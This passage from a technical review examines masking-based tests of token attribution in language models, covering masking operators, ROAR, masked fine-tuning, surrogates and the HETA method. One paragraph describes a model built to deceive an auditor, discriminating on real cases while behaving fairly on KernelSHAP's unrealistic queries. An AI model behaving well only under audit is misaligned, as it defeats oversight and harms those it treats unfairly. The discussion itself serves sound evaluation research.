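| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Blocked attention | 0.0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |

For the instruction-following model, nearly every sentence with a replacement token was out of distribution. This may be partly because the calculation includes the probability of the replacement tokens themselves, and a token that almost never occurs in text makes any sentence improbable. Deletion and blocked attention add no such tokens, so their out-of-distribution rates are better evidence.

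The share of sentences that deletion makes strange varies widely between attribution methods, which matters most when comparing them. Deleting the tokens chosen by a gradient method made 19.9% of sentences strange, while deleting those chosen by KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, made 81.4% strange. KernelSHAP was hardly better than random at finding tokens that would change this model's label, so its high rate doesn't seem to come from choosing important words. A deletion test could therefore show larger losses for KernelSHAP just because its choices break the sentences more badly.

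Fine-tuning may have made the model robust to gaps, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh believe, which would explain the fine-tuned model's near-zero rates. Or it may have damaged the general knowledge of language that made the detector work, leaving the model unable to distinguish odd text from ordinary text. A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, which Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite, supports the second explanation as much as the first.

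For the fine-tuned model, all the operators produced similar rankings of the attribution methods. For the instruction-following model, the rankings agreed well only when trained editing models filled the gaps with fluent text. This is consistent with strange inputs distorting the ranking, but the methods differed little from one another on this model, so any ranking of them is fragile.

### Results on newer models

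BERT is an old model, and Feng and colleagues' models are older. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) comes closest to repeating these tests on current language models. It covers seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and LFM2, on four classification tasks. Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

The test keeps the 20% of tokens that the attribution scores highest and either deletes the rest or replaces them with tokens from other texts. It repeats this with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that preserve less of the prediction than the attribution's selection does, so 50% is chance.

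For attention scores on Llama 3.2 and a sentence-pair task, the win rate is 86.4% with deletion but 42.6%, worse than random, with replacement. On Qwen 2.5 the two rates are nearly equal, at 77.3% and 77.5%. Changing the operator moved five of the 28 combinations of model and task across Basu and Chakraborty's 55% threshold for positive evidence. Which operator gave the higher win rate also varied. For long film reviews it was usually replacement, perhaps because deleting 80% of a review leaves so little recognisable text.

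These results confirm on newer models that the test's outcome can depend on the masking operator, but they don't show which outcome is right. Basu and Chakraborty present replacement as the more natural operator, but in their example it turns "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" into the ungrammatical "gorgeous a seductive an".

They also tested ten models through vendors' interfaces, among them Grok 4 and a Gemini 3 model, by removing steps from the models' written reasoning. They compared their win rate with plain comprehensiveness, which has no random baseline. The verdicts differed in 53 of 120 settings, and in 49 of those only plain comprehensiveness was favourable. On one set of questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but a win rate of 19%. Removing almost anything damaged the output, so a large drop was weak evidence about the chosen steps. These results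 extend the warning to recent models, though for reasoning steps rather than prompt tokens.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full input reduction experiment, including its confidence measurements and human readers, on models from 2025 and 2026. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which a reduction procedure removed an average of 65.3% of the characters in a prompt's worked examples across six language models without changing the logical content of the output. But the procedure removed mostly ordinary prose and kept identifiers and logical expressions, so the shortened examples were terse rather than nonsensical. A fuller replication could use the design in *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), where a fixed model answers questions stripped down, level by level, to certain parts of speech.

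*Prompt Minimization* (2026) reports that large numbers of whitespace or masked tokens lower language models' accuracy by themselves. Plain masking is still used, however. Joshi and colleagues take the drops in their whitespace test as confirmation that their method finds the most critical features. Without a random selection of the same size for comparison, it is unclear whether the filler caused part of such a drop.

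### What the gaps give away

A masked input can also contain too much information. Once the tester has chosen which positions to remove, Covert's condition requires that the masked input not depend on the removed tokens. But the tester chooses those positions using an attribution computed from the whole input, so the positions themselves may reveal what the removed tokens were.

Suppose a model is given a list of ten purchases and asked how many cost more than $100. A good attribution highlights the purchases over $100. If the tester replaces each of these with a mask token, the number of masks equals the answer. A model that counted the masks would give the same output, so the attribution would score poorly despite being correct. A mask's position can also reveal information about the missing word. In "The film is ___ worth seeing", "not" is one of the few words that fit.

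Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this leak for images. They studied tests that train a new classifier on the masked images and measure how much accuracy it loses. Let C be the correct label, M the mask (the pattern of removed pixels) and x′ the masked image. Writing I for mutual information, they split the result of the test into three parts:

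I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The first term is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who had already seen the masked image, and it offsets the second.

In their example, the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and the attribution correctly marks the object for removal. The remaining pixels then carry no information about the side, while the mask carries one bit because both sides are equally likely. If the filler is solid grey, the mask is visible, so the third term is zero and the test measures 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The new classifier can still be perfectly accurate, so the attribution appears worthless. If the filler blends in completely, the third term is one bit, and the test correctly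 measures zero.

To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only the masks from several attribution methods. With the most revealing masks, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. Another small network identified almost without error which pixels had been filled with a fixed colour.

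The leak also seems to explain why tests contradict each other. Eight methods were ranked twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a fixed filler, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. With a filler that blended in better, it was 0.61, but the results still depend somewhat on the mask's shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), blurring the finished attribution maps usually improved their scores on Rong and colleagues' test, although blurring can't add any information about the model.

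These measurements are for images, and the strongest ones involve a classifier that could learn what the masks mean during training. A frozen language model hasn't had that training, so it may ignore the pattern of gaps. The risk is greater if the tester retrains the model on masked prompts to make them familiar, because the model can then learn to use the pattern.

### The case for plain masking

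A trained model is a function, and a masked prompt such as "The capital of is" is a valid input to it, so it is reasonable to test how the model responds to one. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes this case for Shapley values. Shapley methods can set missing features without regard to the others, which can create impossible combinations, or fill them with values that fit the rest. The paper favours the first approach for explaining a model, because then only features that the model uses get credit.

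The paper's evidence is an experiment on loan applications. Changing the features that the first kind of Shapley value ranked highest reduced the predicted risk of default far more than changing those that the second kind ranked highest. This shows that the first kind is useful for finding changes to the input that change the model's output. The result is weaker evidence about neural networks, because the paper explains it with a linear model, which applies the same coefficients to familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A neural network's response to an unfamiliar input can be unrelated to its responses to ordinary ones.

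Researchers still disagree about this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who recommend the first approach for almost all purposes, with Aas, Jullum and Løland, who reject it for managing risk because it queries the model at points that never occur in real data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the objection in its simplest form. If a third feature is always the product of the first two, changing it alone produces an impossible case, and the model's prediction for that case may have no bearing on real cases.

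Basu and Chakraborty defend testing the model as it is. They object to the proposed fix of fine-tuning the model on altered inputs first, which they say answers a question about a hypothetical model. An audit needs to examine the model in use. Hase and colleagues' remark that a single model's drop has an unambiguous cause also supports this approach, although they draw the opposite conclusion.

The other defence is that some models handle missing input well. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out part of a photograph pushed image classifiers towards unrelated classes and made LIME's explanations indistinguishable from random ones. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, can skip the missing patches, and this removed much of the bias. The nearest equivalent for text is to block attention to the removed tokens, which Hase and colleagues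 found that BERT tolerates comparatively well. But blocking attention still made most sentences unusual inputs for Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's instruction-following model, so a tester can't assume that every transformer tolerates it.

The defence of masking applies when someone will actually send the model altered inputs. A developer who wants to shorten a prompt needs to know what the model does with the shorter one, including how it reacts to odd phrasing. Anyone testing the model's resistance to attack also needs to know how it handles altered inputs. In one of Crothers and colleagues' examples, masking the word "vote" changed a news story's classification from "world" to "business", and so did an attacker's replacement of "vote" with "election". *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) adds that users and regulators may want to know how a deployed model handles hypothetical cases, including unrealistic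 ones.

A masked query can be a legitimate question about the model's function without explaining why the model gave a particular answer to an ordinary prompt. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* describes the clearest counterexample, a model built to deceive an auditor. It discriminates illegally on real cases but behaves fairly on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP generates. The resulting attribution hides the discrimination, even though every query the auditor makes is legitimate.

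## Ways to make the test trustworthy

Researchers have tried to repair masking tests by training a model on masked inputs, so that its training data includes gaps like those in the test. They have also tried leaving the model unchanged and replacing the removed tokens with something more natural than a mask or a zero vector. For the KL loss, a perfect repair would remove the mismatch term, because the model's prediction on the masked input would equal the average prediction over the tokens that could fill the gap.

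### Retraining for each attribution

Hooker and colleagues, who raised the out-of-distribution objection in 2019, proposed a remedy in the same paper, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test is called remove and retrain (ROAR):

1. Train a model and compute an attribution for every example in the training and test sets.
2. In both sets, replace a fixed share of each example, such as the top-scored 10%, with an uninformative filler.
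3. Train a new model on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
4. Repeat with larger shares, and compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after random removal.

Training a new model on inputs with gaps rules out unfamiliarity with the gaps as the cause of a low accuracy. Hooker and colleagues ran this test on photographs and found that several widely used gradient methods did no better than a random ranking of the pixels.

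The result depends on what the new model can learn from the remaining data, which may differ from what the original model used. Suppose every review in a dataset gives its verdict in both the first and the last sentence, and the original model uses only the first. A faithful attribution marks the first sentence. When ROAR removes it, the new model learns to use the last one, so accuracy hardly changes and the attribution looks no better than random. Hooker and colleagues accept that their test can't distinguish this case from an unfaithful attribution.

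Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. Their version, Recursive ROAR, removes the top 10% of tokens, retrains the model, computes a new attribution from the retrained model and uses it to choose the next 10%. In the example, the second attribution marks the last sentence, so accuracy falls after the second removal.

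Both versions take a lot of compute. Comparing nine attribution methods at ten levels of removal with five random seeds takes 450 training runs. The new model can also learn to infer the label from which tokens were removed, a leak that Rong and colleagues measured in images. The most basic objection is that the test is run on new models, not on the model that the attributions were meant to explain.

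### Fine-tuning once with random masks

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, replace all this retraining with a single change to fine-tuning. They leave half of each training batch intact. For every example in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. Pretraining for models such as BERT usually masks only 12% or 15% of tokens, while a deletion test masks up to 100%. Because the masks are placed at random, the model can't learn to predict the label from their positions.

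The test follows Recursive ROAR without the retraining. The tester masks the tokens with the highest attribution scores, recomputes the attribution on the masked text, and masks more tokens. The tester then compares the model's accuracy with its accuracy under random masking.

Madsen and colleagues tried masked fine-tuning with RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets and found no loss of accuracy on unmasked text. With every token masked, only the length of the text remains, so a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. RoBERTa fell below that baseline after ordinary fine-tuning but reached it after masked fine-tuning. Masked fine-tuning took roughly twice as many passes through the training data. On two artificial reasoning tasks, the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to train stably, in up to three runs out of five.

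Accuracy is a crude check on whether masked inputs have become familiar, so they added a statistical test called MaSF, which other researchers had developed for image networks:

1. Mask the validation set at random, as in fine-tuning, and record the distribution of each internal value in the model.
2. Run a test input that an attribution has masked, and compute how extreme each internal value is compared with the recorded distribution. This gives one p-value per internal value.
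3. Combine these into one p-value for the input, and then combine the inputs into one p-value for the dataset.

A final p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence that some masked input is out-of-distribution. The masked datasets passed consistently only with masked fine-tuning, and even then a few failed at 100% masking, including one of the reasoning tasks. The researchers attribute these failures to the small number of fully masked examples in the recorded distributions.

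Passing MaSF means only that the test found no evidence of strangeness. Its last step uses Simes's method, which sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and takes the lowest value of N·p₍ₖ₎/k. In a set of 1,000 inputs, a single input with a p-value of 0.001 gives 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so that input alone does not trigger a flag. MaSF checks whether the model's internal values look familiar, not whether its masked prediction equals the average prediction, so a model could pass and still have a mismatch term.

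The table compares the attribution scores from this test with those from Recursive ROAR on SST2 (film-review sentences) and bAbI-2 (one of the reasoning tasks). A score of 0 matches random masking, and a score of 100 means accuracy immediately falls to the level reached when everything is masked. "Unsigned" methods ignore whether a token supports or opposes the answer.

| Attribution | SST2, masked fine-tuning | SST2, Recursive ROAR | bAbI-2, masked fine-tuning | bAbI-2, Recursive ROAR |
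|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Input×Gradient, unsigned | 23.5 | 18.6 | 92.0 | 48.1 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 54.9 | – | 96.3 | – |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | – | 136.0 | – |
| Beam search | 187.3 | – | 139.2 | – |

On SST2, the first three methods rank in the same order under both tests. On bAbI-2, integrated gradients ranks first of the three under masked fine-tuning and last under Recursive ROAR, although the masked fine-tuning scores are close together.

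Scores can exceed 100 because signed methods pick out the tokens that support the correct label. Masking "charming" in "slow but charming" leaves evidence for the wrong label, so accuracy falls below its level on fully masked text. The score therefore partly measures how well a method finds tokens whose removal flips the prediction.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that masking-based methods are the most faithful, but this is partly circular. Leave-one-out uses the same mask on the same model as the test, and the beam search directly searches for the removal order that gives the best test score. They also did not compare against ordinary fine-tuning, because they consider the test invalid for models trained that way, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

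If a developer deploys the model produced by masked fine-tuning, they can test the same model that is in use, which isn't possible with ROAR. If a model is already deployed, masked fine-tuning produces a different model from the one in use. The method also depends on a mask token that the model partly understands from pretraining. For decoder-only models, Madsen and colleagues suggest mixing mask tokens into the input while training continues on next-token prediction, or telling an instruction-following model that the text contains redactions. They leave both ideas to future work.

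### Limiting how much the test removes

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) also fine-tunes the model on random masks, but never removes more of a text in the test than was removed in training. Suppose fine-tuning masks up to 10% of a text. If an attribution marks 40 of 100 tokens as important, the tester removes a random 10 of those 40, repeats this several times and averages the losses.

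To check the method, they added increasing amounts of noise to good attributions, so they knew in advance which versions should rank higher. Their score recovered this order better than earlier tests did on images, time series and text.

The limit makes repeated evidence harder to detect. If a fact appears in three of the 40 marked tokens, a random choice of 10 removes all three only 1.2% of the time. Otherwise, the model can still use a remaining copy, and the loss stays small. The fine-tuned model is again different from the original, which is Basu and Chakraborty's objection to repairs of this kind.

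### Leaving the masked inputs to a surrogate

Another approach never shows a masked input to the model under study. A second model, the surrogate, learns to predict from partial inputs, and the tester compares its predictions with the original model's. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proposed a surrogate called EVAL-X in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They train it on inputs with randomly chosen features missing, minimising

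average of −log q(y | visible features),

where y is the correct label and q is the surrogate's prediction. Their main aim was to catch attributions that smuggle the answer into the choice of positions. A surrogate that has seen only random gaps has had no chance to learn such a code, so it gives the attribution no credit for it.

EVAL-X learns from correct labels, so its predictions describe the data. To describe the model, a tester can train the surrogate on the model's own output distributions and minimise D(P‖q). For each set of visible tokens, the best possible q is the average of P over everything the hidden tokens might be. In the earlier example with tokens A and B, a perfectly trained surrogate would give "yes" a probability of 0.5, and masking either token would produce a loss of 0.368 nats, as it should. If the surrogate's prediction differs from the average, a mismatch term returns,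 though training tends to reduce it.

Even a perfect surrogate can fail to show which words the original model uses. Suppose "refund" and "complaint" always appear together in a set of emails, and the model uses only "refund". With "refund" hidden, the surrogate can predict the model's answer from "complaint", so the loss is zero. This correctly measures information, since "refund" adds none to the rest of the email, but the test would penalise an attribution that correctly gave all the credit to "refund".

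### Filling the gap with plausible words

Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP Models through Input Marginalization*, keep the classifier unchanged and use BERT to predict what could fill the gap. They run the classifier on the text with each candidate inserted and average the predictions, weighted by BERT's probabilities. To save time, they skip very unlikely candidates. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, sample replacements from a language model and average the predictions over the sample.

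Filling the gap with BERT's candidates estimates the average prediction directly and keeps every input to the classifier close to ordinary text. Unlike the decoder-only method of Shilpika and colleagues, BERT uses the words on both sides of the gap and can give all its candidates in one pass. The classifier still needs one run per candidate. BERT's probabilities are only estimates of what usually fills the gap, and errors in them shift the average. The tester has to fill several gaps one after another, because words chosen separately may not fit together.

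Pham, Bui and colleagues (2022) criticised the approach in *Double Trouble*. They point out that a highly predictable word always gets a score near zero, however much the classifier relies on it. Take a review that calls a film "a complete waste of time". Suppose that BERT gives "waste" a probability of 0.98 in that position, and that the classifier's probability of "negative" is 0.95 with "waste" and 0.5 with anything else. The average prediction is

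0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.941,

and the KL loss is less than 0.001 nats. If the classifier instead gave 0.5 for a masked gap, the loss would be 0.49 nats. BERT's guess has put the evidence back.

The tiny loss is a correct measure of information, but someone who wants to know which words the classifier read needs the larger number. Filling the gaps measures the information that the rest of the prompt doesn't supply, so a tester who does this should compare the losses only with attributions meant to measure the same thing.

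Pham and colleagues also argue that the original evidence for input marginalization was biased, because the test and the method both used BERT to fill gaps. They found no evidence, across six measures and three datasets, that input marginalization was better than leave-one-out. However, LIME's scores improved on several tests based on ROAR when BERT was used to make the altered texts LIME learns from more natural. Natural replacements may therefore be more useful when a method removes many words at once, since removing a single word often leaves the text readable.

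### Rewriting the text to change the answer

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh fill the gaps with text that is meant to change the model's answer. They first train an editor, a separate language model. Each training example consists of a text with 5% to 50% of its tokens masked, the text's label and the original text. The editor thereby learns to complete a masked text so that it fits a given label. The test then runs as follows:

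1. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores.
2. Give the editor the masked text and the label that the tested model ranked second.
3. Run the tested model on the edited text. If its answer hasn't changed, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

With a good attribution, the editor should need few masked tokens to change the answer. The edited texts were much more natural than masked ones. For the instruction-following Gemma model, 1.3% to 2.6% of the two Pythia editors' sentences were out-of-distribution, compared with 1% for the original text. The rate was 6.4% to 10.9% for an editor based on the larger GPT-J, and at least 19.9% for deletion.

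The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked for the fine-tuned Gemma model, using the smallest editor and 200 texts per dataset. Lower is better, and texts whose label never changed count as 50%.

| Attribution | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.4 | 31.0 | 42.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Input×Gradient | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
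| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

Leave-one-out's good results are less circular here than they would be in a deletion test, because the method scored tokens by zeroing their embeddings, while the test rewrites them. On news topics, all methods score close to chance. Many of those texts probably reached the 50% limit, which would bring the scores closer together.

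Unsigned integrated gradients does no better than chance in these results, but under masked fine-tuning it slightly beat the gradient norm on film-review sentences. This disagreement may not come from the tests themselves, because the models differ and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps to approximate the integral. Still, a practitioner can draw opposite conclusions about which method to use from two repaired tests.

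The editor's skill also affects the score. In "It is often funny", the word "often" may contribute little to a positive prediction, but if the tester masks it, the editor can write "never" and reverse the prediction. An attribution that ranks "often" first then scores well because the word's position is a good place to insert a negative, even though the model did not rely on the word. The test measures how the prediction responds to a replacement chosen to change it, rather than what the model loses without the token.

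### Adding a little noise

Adding noise to a token's embedding is a gentler change than removing the token. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) uses this to compute attributions. It draws a random vector and, for each token, runs a ten-step search for the largest multiple of that vector that can be added to the embedding without changing the model's top answer. It then takes the smallest of these multiples, adds that much noise to each token in turn, and scores the token by how much the probability of the original answer falls. It repeats the scoring with ten noise vectors. A 100-token prompt needs about 1,000 model runs for the search and another 1,000 for the scores.

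The bound is meant to keep the input within the range the model can handle. Across six models with up to 9 billion parameters, Noiser beat nine other methods on all three tasks. Scores are logarithms of the ratio to a random baseline. Noiser averaged 1.81 on short factual prompts, against 0.59 for the best alternative, and 5.58 against 3.67 on continuing biographies.

However, the evidence comes from a form of soft masking that masks random parts of the tokens' embeddings and may itself produce the unfamiliar inputs that Noiser is meant to avoid. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues add up the two soft-masking scores, and both can improve when a method simply gives more tokens high attribution scores. For their second measure, they have a larger language model guess the answer from the highest-scoring half of the words. This tests whether those words are enough for another model to find the answer,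 which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

A stable answer doesn't prove that the input is familiar either. An embedding with noise added corresponds to no token, and a model may keep its top answer on a very strange input, as the input reduction experiments showed. Small noise also measures something other than removal. If g is the gradient of the answer's probability p and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, then

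p(x + kn) ≈ p(x) + k g·n + ½k² nᵀHn.

The noise is equally likely to point in opposite directions, so the gradient term averages to zero over many draws, leaving the curvature near the original embedding. An essential token can have little curvature there, in which case masking it will produce a large loss and adding noise will not.

### Models that train on masks

Diffusion language models avoid the retraining problem because they are normally trained on masked inputs. In the most common design, training hides a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and the model predicts the hidden ones from the rest. To write an answer, the model starts with a row of masks and replaces them with tokens over several steps.

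The best possible prediction under this training is the average prediction, and a tester could measure how far a real model falls short of it. The tester would fill the gap with each candidate token in turn, average the resulting predictions weighted by the model's own probabilities for those tokens, and compare that average with the model's prediction when the gap is left in place. The difference is an estimate of the mismatch term, based on the model's own probabilities.

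*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies the idea to Steerling-8B, a diffusion model from the company Guide Labs. Its input attributions are integrated gradients that start from the mask embedding, which training has given the meaning "no information at this position". This starting point is better founded than a zero vector or a padding token. But the paper goes too far when it describes the whole path as a series of states the model was trained on. Only the two ends are training inputs, so the model was not trained on, for example, a point halfway between the mask embedding and the embedding of "France".

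Aswal and Hudelot's *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (October 2026) extends integrated gradients to every layer and every step of generating the answer. It starts from a fully masked prompt and holds the tokens generated so far fixed. The attribution scores across all positions should add up to the change in the answer's log-probability score between the masked and the full prompt. Aswal and Hudelot confirmed this to within 0.8% on a 355-million-parameter model.

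That test checks only the total effect of masking. If masking a ten-token prompt lowers the log-probability by 2 nats, an attribution passes by giving each token 0.2, even if one token caused the whole drop. On questions that require a chain of facts, Aswal and Hudelot's method credited the correct chain about as strongly when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. They infer that the errors come from how the model uses the facts. Masking the facts one by one would help test that inference, and they call their scores hypotheses that interventions still have to confirm.

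Familiar masks can also disturb a model. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) gave two diffusion models prompts with 50 worked examples, only ten of them relevant, and a question with a one-token answer. They then added masks after the answer's position. These extra masks hid nothing, yet the accuracy of LLaDA-8B fell by up to 23 percentage points in its base version and 27 in its instruction-following version. Adding dots instead of masks lowered accuracy by 3 and 10 points, respectively. Dream-7B, built from an ordinary decoder-only model, was more robust, losing 6 to 8 points with about 20 extra masks.

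In a masking test, the masks replace prompt tokens instead of following the answer, so these figures don't apply directly. They do show that a mask can affect the output without removing any information. A tester who masks 200 tokens of a long prompt should therefore compare the resulting loss with the loss from 200 randomly placed masks, even on a diffusion model. Fine-tuning also seems able to fix the problem. Piskorz and colleagues trained LLaDA this way to give the same prediction however many extra masks were added, and it regained much of the lost accuracy.

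This work has made masked inputs more familiar to models, but it has not yet shown that masking tests on diffusion models rank attributions more accurately. It also does not justify using masks in ordinary language models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" with a mask token in "He is a green hand" and asserts that this introduces no out-of-distribution artifacts, which conflicts with what Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found for the instruction-following Gemma model.

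### Checking against known answers

A repaired test may still rank attributions wrongly, so researchers have built cases where they know which inputs the model uses. AttributionLab did this with a hand-built image network. In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (2022), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did it for text by planting shortcuts in real datasets. They inserted special tokens into some training texts so that the tokens determined the label, then trained a classifier and confirmed that it relied on them. A faithful attribution should rank the planted tokens at the top.

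Some of the most popular methods did badly even with the simplest shortcuts, while the gradient norm, which many researchers considered too simple, worked remarkably well for BERT. The results also varied with the model and the task. Madsen and colleagues note that Recursive ROAR led to the same general conclusion, but this doesn't show that masking and planted shortcuts rank the methods alike. A model that has learned a crude shortcut may also be easier to explain than one that combines many weak clues.

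In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues present a benchmark for long prompts. They hide a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in unrelated text and ask for the password. The name is invented, so the model can't already know the answer. The hit ratio is the share of the total attribution score that falls on the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question. The table gives percentages for Llama-2-7B.

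| Attribution | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.50 | 1.88 |
| Gradient norm | 11.49 | 2.28 |
| Input×Gradient | 12.20 | 1.68 |
| TDD | 15.57 | 3.37 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.73 | 5.24 |
| AtMan | 19.94 | 4.34 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 6.62 |
| ABO | 41.75 | 18.83 |

ABO is Zhang and colleagues' own method. It adds an adjustable amount to each token's attention scores and searches for the adjustments that make the model's answer most probable. It penalises large adjustments so that most tokens' scores change little. TDD calculates its scores from the token probabilities inside the model, and AT2 learns how to weight the attention heads.

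Much of the fall in the percentages at long lengths, which they describe as a collapse, happens because the same few relevant tokens are mixed with four times as much other text. AT2's hit ratio is 2.8 times that of equal scores at 1,000 tokens and 3.5 times at 4,000, so AT2 improves by this comparison. The gradient norm gets worse, falling from 1.5 times to 1.2.

A low hit ratio is also compatible with a perfect ranking. About 75 of the 4,000 tokens are relevant. If an attribution gave each of them ten times the score of every other token, it would rank all 75 at the top and do very well on a deletion curve. Its hit ratio would still be only

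75 × 10/(75 × 10 + 3,925) = 16%.

Long stretches of irrelevant text can make a model less certain of its answer, so the benchmark's assumption that the unrelated text has no influence is doubtful. Deleting that text and measuring the KL loss would check the assumption.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a removal test, on different questions and models. They deleted the lowest-scored tokens first and measured how often the model still answered correctly. With 90% of the tokens deleted, Qwen3-14B answered correctly 65.1% of the time with ABO's scores, 56.0% with AT2's and 54.1% with AtMan's. The two gradient methods reached about 41%, TDD 39.1% and the baseline with equal scores 3.6%.

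The two tests agree on the top three methods and their order. They disagree about TDD, which beats both gradient methods on the hidden passwords but falls slightly behind them in the removal test. For the six methods that appear in both tests, the rank correlation between these results and the hit ratios at 1,000 tokens is 0.83. This is modest support for masking scores, because the methods are few and the tasks differ. The support is strongest for large differences between methods, while the ranking of close competitors depends on the test.

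## A recent method built on the KL loss

Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA) uses the KL loss to compute an attribution rather than to test one. Pramanik and colleagues presented it in April 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations. The method is for decoder-only models, and it scores how much each prompt token contributed to one target token, such as "Paris". The score of a token is

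score = M(βS + γI).

M estimates how much attention flows from the token to the position where the model predicts the target. S measures how sharply the target's log-probability curves as the token's embedding changes. I is the KL loss from masking the token. The weights β and γ are both 0.5 in the main experiments.

### How HETA computes a score

M builds on attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much of each token reaches a later position. A token can get a lot of attention and still contribute very little, so Pramanik and colleagues multiply the rollout by the size of the vector the token contributes. They add the results over all layers and heads, then rescale the totals so that M sums to one over the prompt.

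S comes from the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the target's log-probability. These show how fast the gradient, or slope, changes as the embeddings change. For a 512-token prompt in GPT-J, which uses 4,096 numbers per embedding, the full table would have more than four trillion entries. HETA multiplies the Hessian by random vectors of +1s and −1s, which doesn't require storing the table, and averages the size of the results.

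For I, the algorithm replaces the token's embedding and runs the model again. The paper lists a zero vector, a mean embedding and a special placeholder as possible replacements, but it doesn't specify which one produced the results.

Suppose that "France" has M = 0.30, S = 0.60 and a KL loss of 1.84 nats. Its score is 0.30 × (0.30 + 0.92) = 0.37. If "The" has M = 0.40, S = 0.10 and a KL loss of 0.002 nats, its score is 0.02, despite the larger M. M, S and the KL loss are never negative, so the score can't show whether a token made the target more or less probable.

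Because M multiplies everything else, a token with a small M gets a low score however large its KL loss. This choice is strange, since Pramanik and colleagues argue that attention shows where a model attends rather than what affects its output. They also prove that a token with no attention path to the target gets a score of zero. This follows from the multiplication and rarely matters, because ordinary attention gives every earlier token at least a little weight.

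### What curvature can and can't detect

Pramanik and colleagues add the curvature term because gradients can miss important inputs. Their example is the function

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2).

At x₁ = x₂ = 0 the gradient is zero, although raising x₁ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1. The second derivatives there are also zero, so S would miss the input too. The paper's smooth version, log(1 + eᶻ), has the same problem, with a slope of 0.0067 and a curvature of 0.0066 at z = −5. In both cases, only a large change to the input reveals the effect, and masking is the only part of HETA that makes one.

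The formula for estimating the curvature term measures only how a token's embedding interacts with itself, although the term is also supposed to capture interactions between tokens. The random vector in the formula covers only one token's embedding, and HETA keeps only the part of the result that belongs to the same token. If the log-probability were the product ab of two one-number embeddings, S would be zero for both tokens, even though each would matter in combination with the other. The appendix defines S differently, using the token's second derivatives with respect to every embedding in the prompt, which would detect the interaction.

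### The component test

Pramanik and colleagues ran reduced versions of HETA on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J to find out what each part contributes. They used the two soft-masking scores, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, on three sets of prompts. A third measure, Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA), uses a dataset they built, in which each example joins an irrelevant story excerpt to a science passage and a question about the passage. DSA is the share of the attribution on the passage's relevant tokens minus the share on the story. Higher is better for all three measures.

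| Version | Soft-NC | Soft-NS | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 9.78 | 2.31 | 4.70 |
| M only | 3.12 | 1.52 | 2.21 |
| Curvature only | 2.89 | 1.45 | 2.97 |
| KL only | 2.23 | 1.21 | 2.74 |
| Curvature and KL, without M | 4.31 | 1.84 | 1.68 |
| Curvature and KL, equal weight for every token | 3.89 | 1.76 | 1.54 |

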